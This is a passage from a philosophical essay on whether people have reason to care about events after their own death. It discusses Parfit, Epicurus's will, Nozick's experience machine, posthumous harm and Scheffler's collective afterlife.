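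Categorical desires need not be about the time after death. If Ana dies with her novel half written, her death frustrates her desire to finish it. It cancels her desire to have lunch whenever she is hungry, because she will not be hungry again. If she wants Ben to flourish and doesn't limit this to her own lifetime, her death neither frustrates nor cancels that desire, and whether it is satisfied still depends on how Ben's life goes.

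### "While I still want it" and "while I am alive"

The desire in the ice cream example depended on still wanting the ice cream, rather than on being alive, as Ana's did. In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) describes such desires as "implicitly conditional on their own persistence". For example, he may now want to swim when the moon rises, but only if he still wants to swim then. Many desires for things people expect to enjoy are like this. Once the desire has gone, fulfilling it would give no satisfaction, so it is natural to drop it.

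Other desires do not depend on our continuing to have them. Parfit imagines meeting a stranger on a train who tells him about her ambitions, hopes and fears. By the end of the journey he strongly wants her to succeed, though he knows that they will never meet again and that this desire will not last. He wants her to succeed even if that happens after his desire has faded.

The example also shows that concern can fade without having been conditional. A teacher may care deeply about her pupils in June and hardly think of them by the following spring. This does not mean that in June she wanted them to do well only until spring. How long someone has a desire is separate from the period the desire is about, and death limits only how long they have it.

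Bricker (1980), in *Prudence*, tests whether a desire is conditional on its own persistence by comparing whole worlds. A diner wants dessert but will not want it after the huge meal he is ordering. If his desire is conditional on its persistence, he now prefers a world where he is full and gets no dessert to one where he is full and gets it. Bricker contrasts him with a man who has spent his whole life driven by a passion to write a masterpiece and win posthumous fame. The man finishes the book, falls fatally ill, and in his last moments decides that he cares nothing for fame and would rather not publish. Bricker thinks that if someone had asked the man in his youth whether to leave the decision to this altered later self, he would have said "definitely not!"

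If death is the end of a person, people stop wanting things when they die, though they can also stop wanting something while still alive. A desire that depends on its own persistence therefore lapses at death, and may lapse long before. A survival-conditional desire need not lapse when someone loses interest. For example, Ana might tell her bank to pay Ben's rent for the rest of her life and to ignore any later instruction to stop, in case dementia turns her against him. She wants him to have the money for as long as she lives, even if she stops wanting this, but that doesn't settle what she wants for him after her death.

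People may confuse both of these conditions with a third. Ana might want Ben to flourish on the condition that she doesn't change her mind about him. If she found out that he had been stealing from her for years, she would no longer want it, and would not feel bound by her earlier wish. Dying is different from changing one's mind, as Parfit has a defender of self-interest point out: when someone dies, their desires become past "without a change of mind". So a desire with this condition can lapse while Ana is alive, but her death alone would not end it.

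Parfit also argues that some desires cannot be conditional on their own persistence. Suppose that he does not believe in an afterlife and wants Venice never to be destroyed, even after he is dead. He cannot want this only on condition that he still wants it then, since he believes that he will no longer exist. For the same reason, the desire cannot be conditional on his survival. But this reasoning applies only to people who already have a desire about what happens after they die, so it does not show that Ana has one about Ben.

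Luper, in *Past Desires and the Dead*, finds a subtle equivocation in an argument that could make posthumous concern look pointless. The argument starts from Parfit's view that people have no reason to fulfil desires they no longer care about. The dead no longer care about anything, so the conclusion is that it does not matter how events after a death affect the dead person's desires. Luper finds that Parfit can accept the starting point without the conclusion. One relevant difference is that a man who has lost interest in Venice can decide now what to do with his money, while a dead man has no present wishes to replace his old ones. In any case, Ana can have a desire for Ben's future today whether or not its later frustration would harm her.

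### Four combinations

Valuing something as an end is independent of caring what happens to it after one's own death, so a person can do both, either one alone, or neither.

| | Concern lapses at death | Concern survives death |
|---|---|---|
| **Valued as an end** | Ana wants Ben to flourish for his own sake, but only while she is alive. | A mortal paperclip maximiser aims for as many paperclips as possible, including after it is gone. |
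| **Valued as a means** | A singer wants her accompanist to stay healthy so that he can play at her concerts. | A mathematician wants there to be mathematicians in the future so that people will remember her theorem. |

The paperclip maximiser in the LessWrong thread about DataPacRat's wish is an imaginary agent whose only terminal goal is to maximise the number of paperclips in the universe. One participant pointed out that if such an agent were mortal, it would make as many paperclips as it could while it lasted and take steps to ensure that the number kept rising afterwards. Its own survival would matter only because it would let the agent make more paperclips.

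An agent whose goal covers paperclips at all times is a clear case of caring about what follows one's death, because its goal includes the paperclips that will exist after it is destroyed. This concern cannot be explained away as sentiment, since the agent does not need to enjoy the thought of future paperclips, hope for gratitude, or imagine itself looking on.

Some ends, unlike the maximiser's, are limited to the agent's own lifetime. A second machine could have as its terminal goal the number of paperclips that exist while it is running. It would value paperclips as ends just as much as the maximiser does. But in its last hour it would have no reason to leave behind a working factory, and it might melt the factory down if that produced a few more paperclips before it stopped. The two machines differ in the object of their goal, as the two versions of Ana do.

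A person can care about later minds without caring for their sake, as the mathematician does. She may be anxious that universities will close and that nobody in 300 years will be able to follow her proof. Suppose she learns that someone has found a flaw that makes the theorem worthless. If she values future mathematicians only as a means, she will stop caring whether there are any. She might still care if she also hoped that they would enjoy their work, but then she would value them partly as ends. Her concern extends past her death, unlike the singer's, because the theorem can be remembered without her, while the singer's concerts end when she dies.

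### Whether anyone cares about others only until death

The example of Ana's cut-off is consistent, but such a person is hard to imagine in detail. Suppose she expects to die on the first of June and has to schedule an operation for Ben. He can have a slightly painful operation the week before or an agonising one the week after. If *W* describes her concern, she will choose the agonising operation. Most people who heard of this choice would doubt that she had ever cared about Ben for his own sake.

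Williams offers a reason for the doubt. The man who wants Mary to be looked after acts on the thought "Mary needs help", not "Mary needs help and I have a desire that she be helped". He is moved by something about Mary. If Ana is moved by the fact that Ben will be in pain, that fact is just as true of the week after her death as of the week before. To ignore the later pain, she needs a further thought about herself, that she will be dead by then.

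This makes it reasonable to assume that the missing premise holds for someone who values a friend as an end, unless there is evidence against it, but the premise still isn't part of the definition. A fact about oneself can be a condition of caring without being its purpose, as with the man who cares about his colleague's welfare only because they became friends. Ana's being alive could be such a condition, though a strange one.

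Survival-conditional concern seems stranger if we change the date of Ana's death. Suppose she expects to live for years and is worried about Ben's operation, which is fixed for July. Her doctor then tells her that she will die in June. If her concern is survival-conditional, the news should end her worry, since she will not be alive for the operation. Many people in her position would worry more, partly because they could no longer be there to help. Someone who felt only relief about the operation would be a real example of survival-conditional concern.

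### Whether the cut-off is arbitrary

A pattern of concern can be strange without being irrational. Parfit's best-known attempt to show that one can be irrational in itself is his example of a man with "Future-Tuesday-Indifference". The man cares in the normal way about pleasures and pains on every other day of his future, and on Tuesdays he cares about what is happening to him then, but he never cares about pains on a *future* Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. He has no false beliefs. He knows that the agony will be just as bad, that it will be his, and that Tuesday is only part of a conventional calendar. Parfit concludes that the man is irrational because he prefers the worse of two pains for no reason.

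Another of Parfit's examples is closer to Ana, because it involves other people. A man cares greatly about everyone who lives less than a mile from his home and little about anyone further away. After a flood he gives generously to victims within the mile, but he will not help people a mile and a quarter away, because he cares less about their suffering and not because he wants to limit his giving. Parfit thinks this pattern of concern is irrational, because it depends on a "purely positional" property and draws an arbitrary line. He does not object to caring more about one's own community.

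Ana's cut-off looks open to the same criticism. The pain Ben would suffer in the week after her death differs from the pain he would suffer in the week before only in when it occurs. Her concern also drops from full strength to nothing at her death, rather than fading gradually with distance in time.

She could answer that her death, unlike a Tuesday, is not an arbitrary date, because it ends her power to help Ben and her friendship with him. Her loss of power does not explain much, since she can still do things now that will affect him later, such as paying into the fund. The end of the friendship is a more promising reason. Parfit notes that a doctor has special obligations to her current patients but not to those who have moved to another doctor. If Ana's concern belongs to a friendship that both people have to be alive to share, it might reasonably end when the friendship does. This would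 justify caring about Ben only as much as she cares about a stranger, but not complete indifference to him unless she is also indifferent to strangers. A mother could not use this answer because, as Parfit says, her children could not exist without being her children.

The charge of arbitrariness does not apply to Bob, the doubter from the LessWrong thread, if he cares only about his own good. On his view nothing good or bad will happen to him after he dies, so when he disregards that time he isn't ignoring any pleasure or pain he would otherwise count. Parfit allows that having no concern for others, though deplorable, may not be irrational. The charge is a problem for someone who cares about other people for their own sakes but not about what happens to them after his own death.

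The philosopher Sharon Street has defended Future-Tuesday-Indifference. According to *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a blog post replying to her, she imagines a man called Indy who is indifferent to Tuesday pain both beforehand and on the day. When he is in pain on a Tuesday, he stays calm and detached, rather like a Buddhist monk walking on hot coals. Because he does not suffer in the ordinary way, scheduling his pains for Tuesdays no longer seems so irrational.

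The post answers that Indy may just be avoiding suffering. If someone locked him in a dungeon, he could work out that it was Tuesday by noticing that he had stopped minding pain. To separate the two explanations, the post imagines giving him a choice between intense suffering on Tuesday and moderate suffering on Wednesday, both produced by a machine that controls his whole experience. On Tuesday the machine can make him believe it is Wednesday, so that he will not become detached. If he chooses Wednesday, he was never really indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays. If he chooses Tuesday, he seems as irrational as Parfit's original man.

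Street's defence would not help Ana even if it worked for Indy. It makes Indy reasonable by supposing that pain hurts him less on Tuesdays, but Ben will feel the operation just as much whether or not Ana is alive.

Followers of Hume have a more general defence. Parfit attributes to Hume the view that reasoning concerns only beliefs and what is true or false. A desire cannot be false, so it is unreasonable only if it involves some mistake in belief, and Ana has made none. She knows that Ben will suffer after her death and that it will be as bad for him as any other suffering. She does not care about it, and on this view she needs no further reason for her ends.

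Williams takes Hume's side on a related question. He argues that no purely rational process can require a man to move from desires for himself to desires for others, or from wanting good things for one particular person to wanting them for people in general. If he is right, it is hard to see how reason could require Ana to extend her concern for Ben past her own death. In *Interview with Derek Parfit*, Parfit (1995) rejects the view that people can care about anything and need no reasons for it, a view he says has become dominant in much of philosophy and economics. He does not think every odd desire is irrational. In *Reasons and Persons* he calls wanting there to be parsley on the moon, an example from Thomas Nagel, "an excellent whim". He objects to preferring a worse pain to a milder one, or caring less about someone's suffering, just because of where or when it happens.

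The dispute is still open. Podgorski (2025), in *Rationality and Time Bias*, observes that by common sense some ways of caring about time are acceptable and others are not, but that the difference is surprisingly hard to justify. That discussion is mainly about the timing of people's own experiences. Ana's indifference seems harder to defend than most of the biases in it, because it harms someone other than her. That is a strong moral objection to her cut-off. Whether it also shows that she is irrational depends on whether Parfit is right that there can be reasons for caring about one thing rather than another.

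However, the Humean defence is little help in arguing DataPacRat out of caring about the future. If ends need no further reason, then neither does wanting thinking beings to exist in a thousand years, and "why should you care?" is no more an objection to that wish than to wanting to be happy next week. If ends do need reasons, DataPacRat can point to the good lives those beings might have, and "you'll be dead" doesn't show that those lives would be any less good.

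## The objection that nothing matters to the dead

"You'll be dead" can mean more than that Ana will no longer want anything or be able to help Ben. It can also mean that nothing will be good or bad for her any more. Epicurus, who taught philosophy in Athens around 300 BC, argued for this in a letter to a follower called Menoeceus. The letter survives in *Vitae philosophorum*, a collection of philosophers' lives by the ancient biographer Diogenes Laertius. In R. D. Hicks's translation of 1925, Epicurus writes that "good and evil imply sentience, and death is the privation of all sentience". Applied to events after a death, the argument is:

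1. Something is good or bad for a person only if that person experiences it.
2. The dead experience nothing.
3. Therefore, nothing that happens after a person's death is good or bad for that person.

Premise 1 is the experience requirement, the claim that only what enters a person's experience can matter to that person. "Matter to" here means "be good or bad for", not "be something the person cares about".

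The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Death* (2002) sets out a longer version of the objection, which allows that some things are bad only through their effects. An unnoticed infection, for example, is bad for a patient if it will make her ill. Events after a death come too late to cause the dead person any experiences, so they cannot be bad for that person in this way.

The argument is also consistent with death itself being bad. In the encyclopedia's example, Hilda dies painlessly at 25. If she had lived, she would have had 25 good years and then five bad ones, so dying when she did made her life as a whole worse than it would have been. Even someone who thinks that only pleasure and pain count can accept this. But nothing that happens to Hilda's sister the year after Hilda's death can change how much pleasure or pain Hilda's life contained.

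Step 3 is about what is good or bad for the dead, and doesn't tell the living what to care about. To reach "so why should you care?", the doubter needs two more steps:

4. A person has reason to care about an event only if it is good or bad for that person.
5. Therefore, nobody has reason to care now about what happens after their own death.

Premise 4 is a form of egoism about reasons, and it does not mention death. Suppose a stranger in another country has a toothache today and Ana never hears about it. The toothache is not bad for Ana, so by premise 4 she has no reason to care about it. Someone who accepts this can say "it isn't happening to you" about strangers who are alive now, so Ana's death adds nothing to the objection. If Ana does have a reason to care about the stranger, premise 4 is false.

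James Warren explains in *Epicurus' Dying Wishes* that Epicurus thought whatever causes no disturbance when it is present causes only "empty distress" when someone anticipates it. Warren gives the example of a dental patient who has no good reason to dread treatment because he knows the anaesthetic will prevent all pain. But the example is convincing only because nobody will be hurt. If a father is taking his daughter to have a tooth out without an anaesthetic, he won't feel the extraction either, but his distress is not empty, because she will feel it.

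The Roman poet Lucretius, a follower of Epicurus, compared the time after death with the time before birth. People do not mind having missed the centuries before they were born, so he thought they should not mind missing the centuries after they die. The comparison leads to a different conclusion when applied to what happens to other people. Someone can be sorry for the victims of a plague that ended long before she was born, although it was never bad for her. If that is reasonable, it is hard to see why she should be indifferent to a plague that will begin after she dies.

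### Epicurus's will

Epicurus himself made careful arrangements for after his death. In his will, which Diogenes Laertius preserves, he left his property to Amynomachus and Timocrates on condition that they let his successor Hermarchus and the school use the garden. He also provided for the son and daughter of his friend Metrodorus, who had died seven years earlier. The heirs were to take care of the son as long as he lived and studied with Hermarchus. They were to support the daughter, provided that she obeyed Hermarchus, and to pay her dowry when she married a member of the school whom Hermarchus chose. Epicurus also planned for the possibility that Hermarchus would die before the children grew up. Shortly before he died, in great pain, he wrote a letter asking a friend to watch over them.

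About two centuries later, Cicero used the letter against Epicurus in *De Finibus*. He asks why Epicurus commended the children to a friend if every good is a pleasure of the body. Cicero admires the letter, which he takes as evidence that Epicurus was good without any thought of his own advantage and that his conduct refuted his books. He is ruder about the will, though he objects to the celebrations rather than to anything about the children. Epicurus had told his heirs to celebrate his birthday every year and to pay for a monthly gathering in memory of Metrodorus and himself. Cicero thinks this absurd in a man who taught that nothing after death concerns us.

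The birthday and the children raise different problems. If Epicurus thought that the celebrations would be good for him, he contradicted step 3. Providing for the children conflicts only with premise 4, because he could do it while believing that their welfare would do him no good. Warren similarly traces the trouble to Epicurus's egoism rather than to his hedonism. On Warren's reading, Epicurus thought that the only good for each person was that person's own pleasure. Someone who thought that pleasure was good whoever felt it would have an obvious reason to provide for two orphans.

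An Epicurean could reply that, while he was alive, Epicurus enjoyed the thought that the children would be safe. Warren finds this too weak, because someone who wants only pleasant thoughts can have them without doing anything further. Epicurus drew up a legal document and apparently lodged it, or a related bequest, in the public archive of Athens. He would hardly have done this unless he wanted people to carry out his instructions. Warren adds that if distress about events one will never experience is empty, pleasure in them ought to be empty too.

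Bill Wringe defends the Epicurean in *Epicurean Wills, Empty Hopes, and the Problem of Post Mortem Concern* (2016) by appealing to hope, which is different from merely imagining something nice. Hope tends to be more pleasant when what one hopes for is likely. A valid will makes it more likely that the children will be safe, so writing one makes the hope more pleasant. What one hopes for doesn't have to bring pleasure when it happens. A cricket fan may enjoy hoping for a win even if he knows he will lose all interest once the match is over.

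Wringe also argues that such a hope need not be empty. On his account, an emotion is empty only if it involves accepting something that is both false and harmful. The fear of death meets this description, since it is unpleasant and, according to Lucretius, makes people cowardly and greedy. Hoping that one's children will prosper does no comparable damage, so an Epicurean could keep the hope even if it rested on a mistake. Wringe cites the Epicurean writer Philodemus, who thought that even a sensible man feels a "natural sting" at leaving his family in hardship.

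This gives an Epicurean a possible motive for writing a will, though Wringe concedes that it is not most people's motive. The father he describes provides for his children in order to keep himself hopeful. If he could not tell a forged certificate from a valid will, the forgery would keep him just as hopeful. The hope also needs explaining, because a father cannot enjoy hoping that his children will prosper unless he already wants them to. If he wants it for their sake, he already has the kind of concern that Cicero admired in Epicurus.

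A different Epicurean reply appeals to friendship. In *De Finibus*, the Epicurean spokesman Torquatus argues that people cannot live pleasantly without friends, and cannot keep friends without loving them as much as themselves. In *How can writing a will be justified in Epicureanism?*, a post on an Epicurean forum, wbernys (2026) summarises Orestis Karatzoglou's version of this argument, in which promising to care for friends after one's death strengthens the trust between them. Warren considers the related idea that heirs who know about a legacy will be grateful in advance. But a man who wants only their trust or gratitude needs them to believe in the will only while he is alive, so he has no reason to mind what happens to it after he dies.

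Friendship explains even less well the case of another Epicurean, Diogenes of Oinoanda, who lived in the second century AD. When he was old and ill, he had a huge inscription of Epicurean teaching put up in his city. He explained that helping future generations was also a matter of justice, because they "belong to us" even though they are not yet born. Those readers could never do anything for him. Epicureans explained justice as an agreement that benefits everyone who is party to it, and a dying man has little to gain from one.

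Warren's most charitable suggestion is that Epicurus was adapting to Athenian law. Hermarchus could not inherit the garden because he was not a citizen, so the school needed citizens as legal heirs. This explains the form of the will, but not why a dying man would care whether the school survived or what became of a friend's daughter. Cicero seems right that Epicurus cared about these things for their own sake. If so, the will and the letter are a good reason to doubt premise 4, but they don't show that the dead can be harmed.

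### The experience machine

The best-known challenge to the experience requirement is Robert Nozick's *The Experience Machine* (1974), which does not involve death. Nozick imagines a machine that can give people any experiences they like. You would float in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain while seeming to write a great novel or make a friend. You could choose a lifetime of experiences in advance, and once inside you would not know you were in a tank. Nozick asks whether you would plug in for life, and expects you to refuse.

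According to God and the Good Life's *The Experience Machine*, Nozick thinks people would refuse to plug into the machine partly because they want to *do* certain things, not just have the experience of doing them. *Lecture Supplement on Robert Nozick's "The Experience Machine"* describes how he then adds a transformation machine, which would turn you into any sort of person you wanted to be, and a result machine, which would also produce real results in the world. Nozick thinks people would still refuse, because they want to live their own lives in contact with reality.

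Events in the outside world make no difference to the experience of someone in the tank or someone who has died. If it matters to the person in the tank whether her friends are real, then an event can matter to someone who never finds out about it.

But it is not clear what a refusal proves. *What we learn from the experience machine* (2011) compares Nozick's short passage to a Rorschach test, because different readers seem to find different arguments in it. A woman might refuse because she thinks life in the tank would be worse for her, which contradicts premise 1. Or she might expect life in the tank to be better for her but refuse because her brother needs her, in which case she rejects only premise 4. Nozick tries to exclude reasons like this by supposing that other people can plug in too, so nobody has to stay behind to look after them. But she might still want her brother to have a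 real life rather than an imaginary one.

Those who accept the experience requirement can also question the intuition. People may refuse the machine because they don't trust it, or because they are attached to the life they know. To control for this attachment, we can imagine waking up to learn that our lives so far have taken place in a tank, and that our real lives outside would be less pleasant. If someone would rather go back into the tank, losing contact with reality was probably not their reason for refusing the machine.

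Experientialists can judge a life by more than the amount of pleasure in it. Kraut (2024) discusses the machine alongside a puzzle about an oyster that feels no pain and only the mildest pleasure. If only the amount of pleasure counts, the oyster will have had a better life than the luckiest human being if it lives long enough. Anyone who finds this absurd can say that rich and varied experiences are worth more than dull ones. This gives up a simple form of hedonism but keeps the claim that only experiences count.

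### A dying father's choice

Suppose a father has one day to live and has to choose between two futures. In the first, his children will thrive, but he will spend the day believing they are ruined. In the second, his children will be ruined, but he will spend the day believing they are thriving. Either way, he will forget choosing and never learn the truth.

Many parents would choose the first future. In the similar case of the two pills, the friend lived or died during the chooser's lifetime. Here, almost everything the father gains for his children comes after his death, and he gives up his last chance of happiness to secure it.

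The experientialist might answer that the father is protecting his own feelings, because he could not bear to be the man who ruined his children. But he would forget that thought after a minute, whereas the false belief would make him miserable for a day. If he wanted only to feel better, he should choose the second future. His horror at ruining his children also suggests that he already cares about them.

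A more promising explanation may be that ordinary life has taught people to distrust comforting lies, because lies usually come out. People might then favor the first future partly because they don't fully imagine that the father will never find out. But a father can fully understand that he will never find out and still not want his children to be ruined.

The experientialist's best answer is to agree with the father. The first future is worse for him and better for his children, and he is making a sacrifice. This is consistent with premise 1, because what is good for someone can differ from what that person cares about. Something can also be good for a person who doesn't care about it, as when fluoride in the water protects the teeth of a man who has never heard of it. The father's choice is evidence of what he cares about, but it can't establish whether he benefits when his children thrive.

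A better test for benefit is to compare two fathers who never have to choose. Both die happy, believing that their children will thrive, but only one of them is right. People disagree much more about whether he had the better life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a parent who wants a daughter to be happy after she has moved too far away for them to ever be in touch again. Her happiness is good for the parent according to theories on which fulfilled desires are good for people, but experientialists think it is good only for her.

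### Whether the dead can be harmed

The same disagreement continues in the debate about posthumous harm, or harm to someone from events after their death. Aristotle reports a popular belief that the fortunes of a dead man's children can be good or bad for him, just as they can for a living man who doesn't know about them. The philosopher Joel Feinberg analysed harm as a setback to someone's interests, including interests in how things turn out after their death.

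According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, George Pitcher holds that the setback harms the living person who had the desire. Suppose a woman wants her reputation to remain good, and someone slanders her after she dies. The slander makes it true that, while she was alive and cared about her reputation, it was going to be ruined. On Pitcher's view, she was worse off all along, although nobody could have known it.

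This need not involve causation backwards in time. If a man promises on Monday to return a book on Friday and then keeps the book, his failure on Friday makes it true that he made a promise on Monday that he would break, but it doesn't change anything that happened on Monday. It is harder to say whether a truth of this kind can affect how well someone is doing. David Velleman thinks it cannot, because we regard a person's present well-being as a fact about the present rather than a relation to the future. Ernest Partridge argues that an event can harm someone by thwarting a desire only if the person still has that desire when the event happens.

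Critics also disagree about whether the dead can be wronged. Partridge thinks someone who breaks a deathbed promise may wrong the dead person without harming them. According to the encyclopedia, James Taylor argues in *Death, posthumous harm, and bioethics* that the dead can be neither harmed nor wronged.

David Boonin defends posthumous harm in *Dead Wrong* (2019), starting from cases in which the victim is alive. Many people think a secret affair can harm a wife who never finds out. If it harms her by frustrating her desire for a faithful husband, then events after her death should be able to harm her too, since they can also frustrate her desires. This is a good argument against anyone who accepts that the living can be harmed without knowing it but denies that the dead can be. But a consistent experientialist will deny that the affair harms the wife, however badly her husband has behaved.

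Desire-based theories of harm must also specify which desires count. Parfit's wish for the stranger on the train to succeed is a problem for the simplest version. If she succeeds years later, his wish is fulfilled, but it is hard to believe that his own life has gone any better. Parfit makes this objection in an appendix to *Reasons and Persons*, using a similar case in which a stranger recovers from an apparently fatal disease. He then considers a narrower theory, the "Success Theory", which counts only desires about one's own life.

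Parfit illustrates the Success Theory with a parent living in exile who will never hear what has become of his children. One of the things he most wanted was to be a successful parent. If their lives go badly partly because of mistakes he made in raising them, he has failed as a parent and his life has gone worse, even though he doesn't know it. This can also be true after he dies. But if an earthquake ruins their lives, he has not failed as a parent. His wish that they be happy is frustrated, but because that wish was about their lives and not his own, the Success Theory does not count this as making his life worse.

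The restriction makes posthumous harm more plausible, but it covers only part of what people want for others. Ana's wish for Ben to flourish is mainly about Ben, so on the Success Theory his misery after her death might not be a misfortune for her. Parfit would gain nothing from the success of the woman on the train either, but few people would call him foolish for wanting it.

### Whether a life keeps its value for a person after death

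In *Permanent Value*, Christopher Frugé asks whether a person's life is still good for them after they die. He calls the view that it is not "temporal nihilism". A temporal nihilist can agree that someone's life was good for them while it lasted, but thinks that after their death it is, for them, as if they had never lived.

Frugé accepts that later events can change what earlier ones are worth to someone. A poor student's years of hardship at medical school are worth it if the student becomes a successful surgeon, but pointless if the student has a breakdown and fails. He compares well-being over a lifetime to savings in an account, which keep their value after the banknotes have gone but can also lose it. Temporal nihilists think that a person's lifetime well-being falls to nothing at death, because things are valuable for people only while those people have attitudes towards them, and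 the dead have none.

On this view, something can be valuable for a person at a given time only if the person is alive at *that* time. Frugé proposes requiring only that the person has been alive at *some* time. His main example is Anima, who spends a lifetime trying to save species from extinction and dies in an accident. Technicians freeze the body and bring Anima back a thousand years later. Before the accident, during the thousand years and after the revival, opponents deliberately wipe out species. Frugé thinks it would be odd if this were bad for Anima before the death and after the revival but not in between.

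He then removes any capacity for life during the gap by having a machine scatter Anima's atoms and put them back together a thousand years later. In the last version, the machine breaks and Anima never returns. Frugé thinks the extinctions are just as bad for Anima in this case. In his view, things can keep their value for people who never abandoned the attitudes that gave them that value, and people don't abandon a cause by dying.

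The step to the last version is open to doubt. If Anima is going to return, the extinctions during the gap will matter to a living person, who will wake up in a world with fewer species. If Anima never returns, a critic can say that the extinctions defeat Anima's cause without being bad for Anima. Frugé also has to explain who has the value once the person is dead. It can't be the corpse, because corpses decay, so he tentatively suggests that dead people continue to exist as abstract objects, which is a lot to accept in order to keep a value that nobody will ever experience.

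Anima doesn't need to settle whether temporal nihilism is true before deciding how to live. Temporal nihilism concerns what is valuable *for the dead person*, and Anima had a different reason for protecting other species.

### Concern without harm

Partridge shows how someone can deny that the dead can be harmed and still take wills seriously. He thinks people are justified in making wills because they have a capacity for "moral abstraction", meaning that other people and institutions can matter to them in themselves, even at times and places they will never experience. On this view, a mother can write a will because the money will be good for her son, without having to imagine that she will share in it.

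The experience requirement even helps to explain why she should. Suppose that only experiences are good or bad for anyone. Ben will still have experiences after Ana dies. If he is in agony, that will be bad for him even by the strictest Epicurean standard, and Ana can prevent it by paying into the fund now. This reason does not depend on her own projects needing later generations, the point the philosopher Samuel Scheffler uses to answer the question "so what?". To deny that she has any reason to help, the doubter has to return to premise 4, the claim that only her own good can give her a reason.

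Whether the dead can be harmed matters more for wishes that nobody else has a stake in. Warren gives the example of wanting one's ashes scattered over Parker's Piece, a park in Cambridge. If no living person minds where the ashes go, it is hard to say what would be bad about ignoring this wish unless doing so harms or wrongs the person who had it. Someone who becomes convinced that the dead can be neither harmed nor wronged may reasonably stop caring about their ashes, or about birthday parties in their memory, but this gives them no reason to stop caring about a friend's children.

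## When one's own projects depend on later generations

A scientist may spend her career looking for a cure for cancer without expecting anyone to find it in her lifetime. If she learned that nobody would be alive to use it, she would probably see much less point in her work. Her work gives her a stake in later generations, whether or not anything can harm her after she dies.

Scheffler (2012) argues in his Berkeley lectures, *The Afterlife*, that many of the things people care about depend on later generations. His subject is the "collective" afterlife, the continued life of other people after one's own death. He does not believe in an afterlife in the usual sense, which he calls the "personal" afterlife. When he describes what "we" would feel, he means himself and anyone who shares his attitudes, however many there are.

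### Asteroids and infertility

Scheffler's lectures begin with a "doomsday scenario" in which you will live a normal lifespan but know that a giant asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after your death. He asks how this knowledge would change the rest of your life. He grants that he has left out a lot, such as whether anyone else knows, and that people can only guess how they would react.

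The asteroid would also kill everyone you love who is still alive. That would be horrifying even if the rest of the world survived, and the horror can make other reactions hard to notice. Scheffler therefore adds an "infertility scenario" from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men* (1992), in which no one has been born for more than 25 years. Nobody has to die early, but people grow old knowing that no one will come after them.

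Most of James's characters become apathetic. They lose interest even in sex, so the British government, which hopes the infertility will pass, opens pornography shops to encourage them. Some people lavish attention on dolls. An Oxford don who narrates part of the story tries to enjoy books, music and wine, but rarely can. Scheffler assumes only that in an infertile world people would lose confidence in the value of many of their activities, see less reason to do them, and become emotionally detached from them. He calls this the "afterlife conjecture". He gives James's guesses no special authority, and he does not need all of them to be right.

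### From dismay to dependence

Scheffler thinks few people would be indifferent to an asteroid destroying the Earth just because they would already be dead. If the prospect dismays them, something they will never experience matters to them. Their present distress cannot be the only thing that matters to them, because they would not be distressed if the destruction of the Earth did not already matter to them.

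People would be especially likely to give up a project if its success may be a long way off, or if its value lies in benefits to many people over a long time. Cancer research has both features. Much political reform and work on making buildings safe in earthquakes have at least one. People who keep up a tradition also rely on successors, because they want others to look after what they value once they no longer can. Fewer people would want children if the children were sure to die within thirty days of their parents. Scheffler is less certain about art and scholarship, where people often assume they will have a future audience. He expects comfort and pleasure to be affected least, though the novel suggests that even these might suffer.

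The prospect of one's own death does not have the same effect. Cancer researchers know that they may die long before anyone finds a cure, and they carry on cheerfully. Everyone now alive will die before long, yet governments do not treat this as an emergency. Universal infertility would cause no additional deaths and would only prevent the births of people whom nobody knows, but Scheffler expects that people would regard it as a catastrophe.

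He concludes that in one respect the survival of other people matters more to us than our own. We depend on it more, because many other things would stop mattering to us if other people did not survive. This doesn't mean that people fear human extinction more than their own death, or that they work harder to prevent it.

Scheffler finds it unsurprising that researchers would give up on a goal they could no longer reach, but remarkable that people so willingly work towards goals that nobody will reach until after they have died. A person whose concern for others was survival-conditional would have no reason to adopt such goals, unless the work was also worth doing for some other reason. The habits of actual researchers are therefore better evidence against that kind of concern than anyone's guess about how people would react to an asteroid.

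### Why a condition is not just a means

On Scheffler's account, the collective afterlife matters in its own right and is also a condition of other things mattering. He uses two comparisons to explain how the second claim differs from saying that later people are a means to a worthwhile life now, though the two can sound alike.

Without oxygen, everyone would be dead and nothing would matter to anyone. A mineral deficiency might also make people lose confidence in the value of what they do. But nobody would conclude that the mineral matters more to them than their own future. They want it only for its effects, and the deficiency causes them to lose interest without giving them a reason to. By contrast, the end of humanity would give a medical researcher a reason to stop, because without future patients her work would no longer matter.

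The two cases also differ in what would fix them. A researcher with a deficiency can take a supplement and go back to work. Scheffler imagines a drug that would make people falsely believe in the collective afterlife. The drug would also restore their enthusiasm, but before taking it they would not expect it to make their work valuable again.

This leads him to separate three claims:

- **Attitudinal:** many things matter to people only because they are confident that others will live on.
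- **Evaluative:** those things are valuable only if others really will live on.
- **Justificatory:** people are justified in attaching importance to those things only if others really will live on.

The afterlife conjecture directly supports only the attitudinal claim. At most it suggests that people tacitly *accept* the other two claims, which might still be false. Scheffler allows that, in an infertile world, a historian who abandoned his research on Bulgarian military history might be making a mistake, but he finds it much less plausible that a cancer researcher who abandoned her work would be making one.

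However, the contrast between causes and reasons is not enough to show whether someone is valued as an end or as a means. The singer in an earlier example valued her accompanist only because he could play at her concerts, yet if he died, she too would have a *reason* to stop rehearsing. To show that people value later generations as ends, Scheffler needs his other claim, that the survival of those generations matters in its own right.

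The dependence supports that claim better for some projects than for others. A researcher who works for the sake of future patients values her research as a means to their health. Her work would lose its point without patients, just as penicillin was worth nothing to the brother apart from its effect on his sister. A mathematician who wants people to remember her theorem values later people only as a means to that. News of universal infertility would dismay both women, but only the researcher's dismay would show that she values later people as ends.

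Scheffler himself says he has found mostly dependence on later generations rather than unsuspected altruism. According to Timmerman's *Doomsday Needn't Be So Bad*, Harry Frankfurt and Niko Kolodny, two philosophers who responded to the lectures, suggested that the concerns Scheffler describes are distinctly egoistic. That seems right about the mathematician, and about anyone who wants humanity to continue only so that their own life will have been worthwhile.

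Timmerman imagines a case where no such projects are at stake. Suppose there is overwhelming evidence that intelligent beings will appear on a distant planet in 2030 and flourish for hundreds of millions of years. Then it turns out that a black hole will destroy the planet just before they emerge. Timmerman thinks it would be callous to feel nothing about this, even though it is no worse for anyone who exists. No career on Earth depends on those beings, so any regret would have to be about the lives they could have had. Most people would probably feel mild regret. They would be far more dismayed by human infertility, so much of that dismay probably does come from their own projects and attachments.

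### Whether other people's experiences explain the dismay

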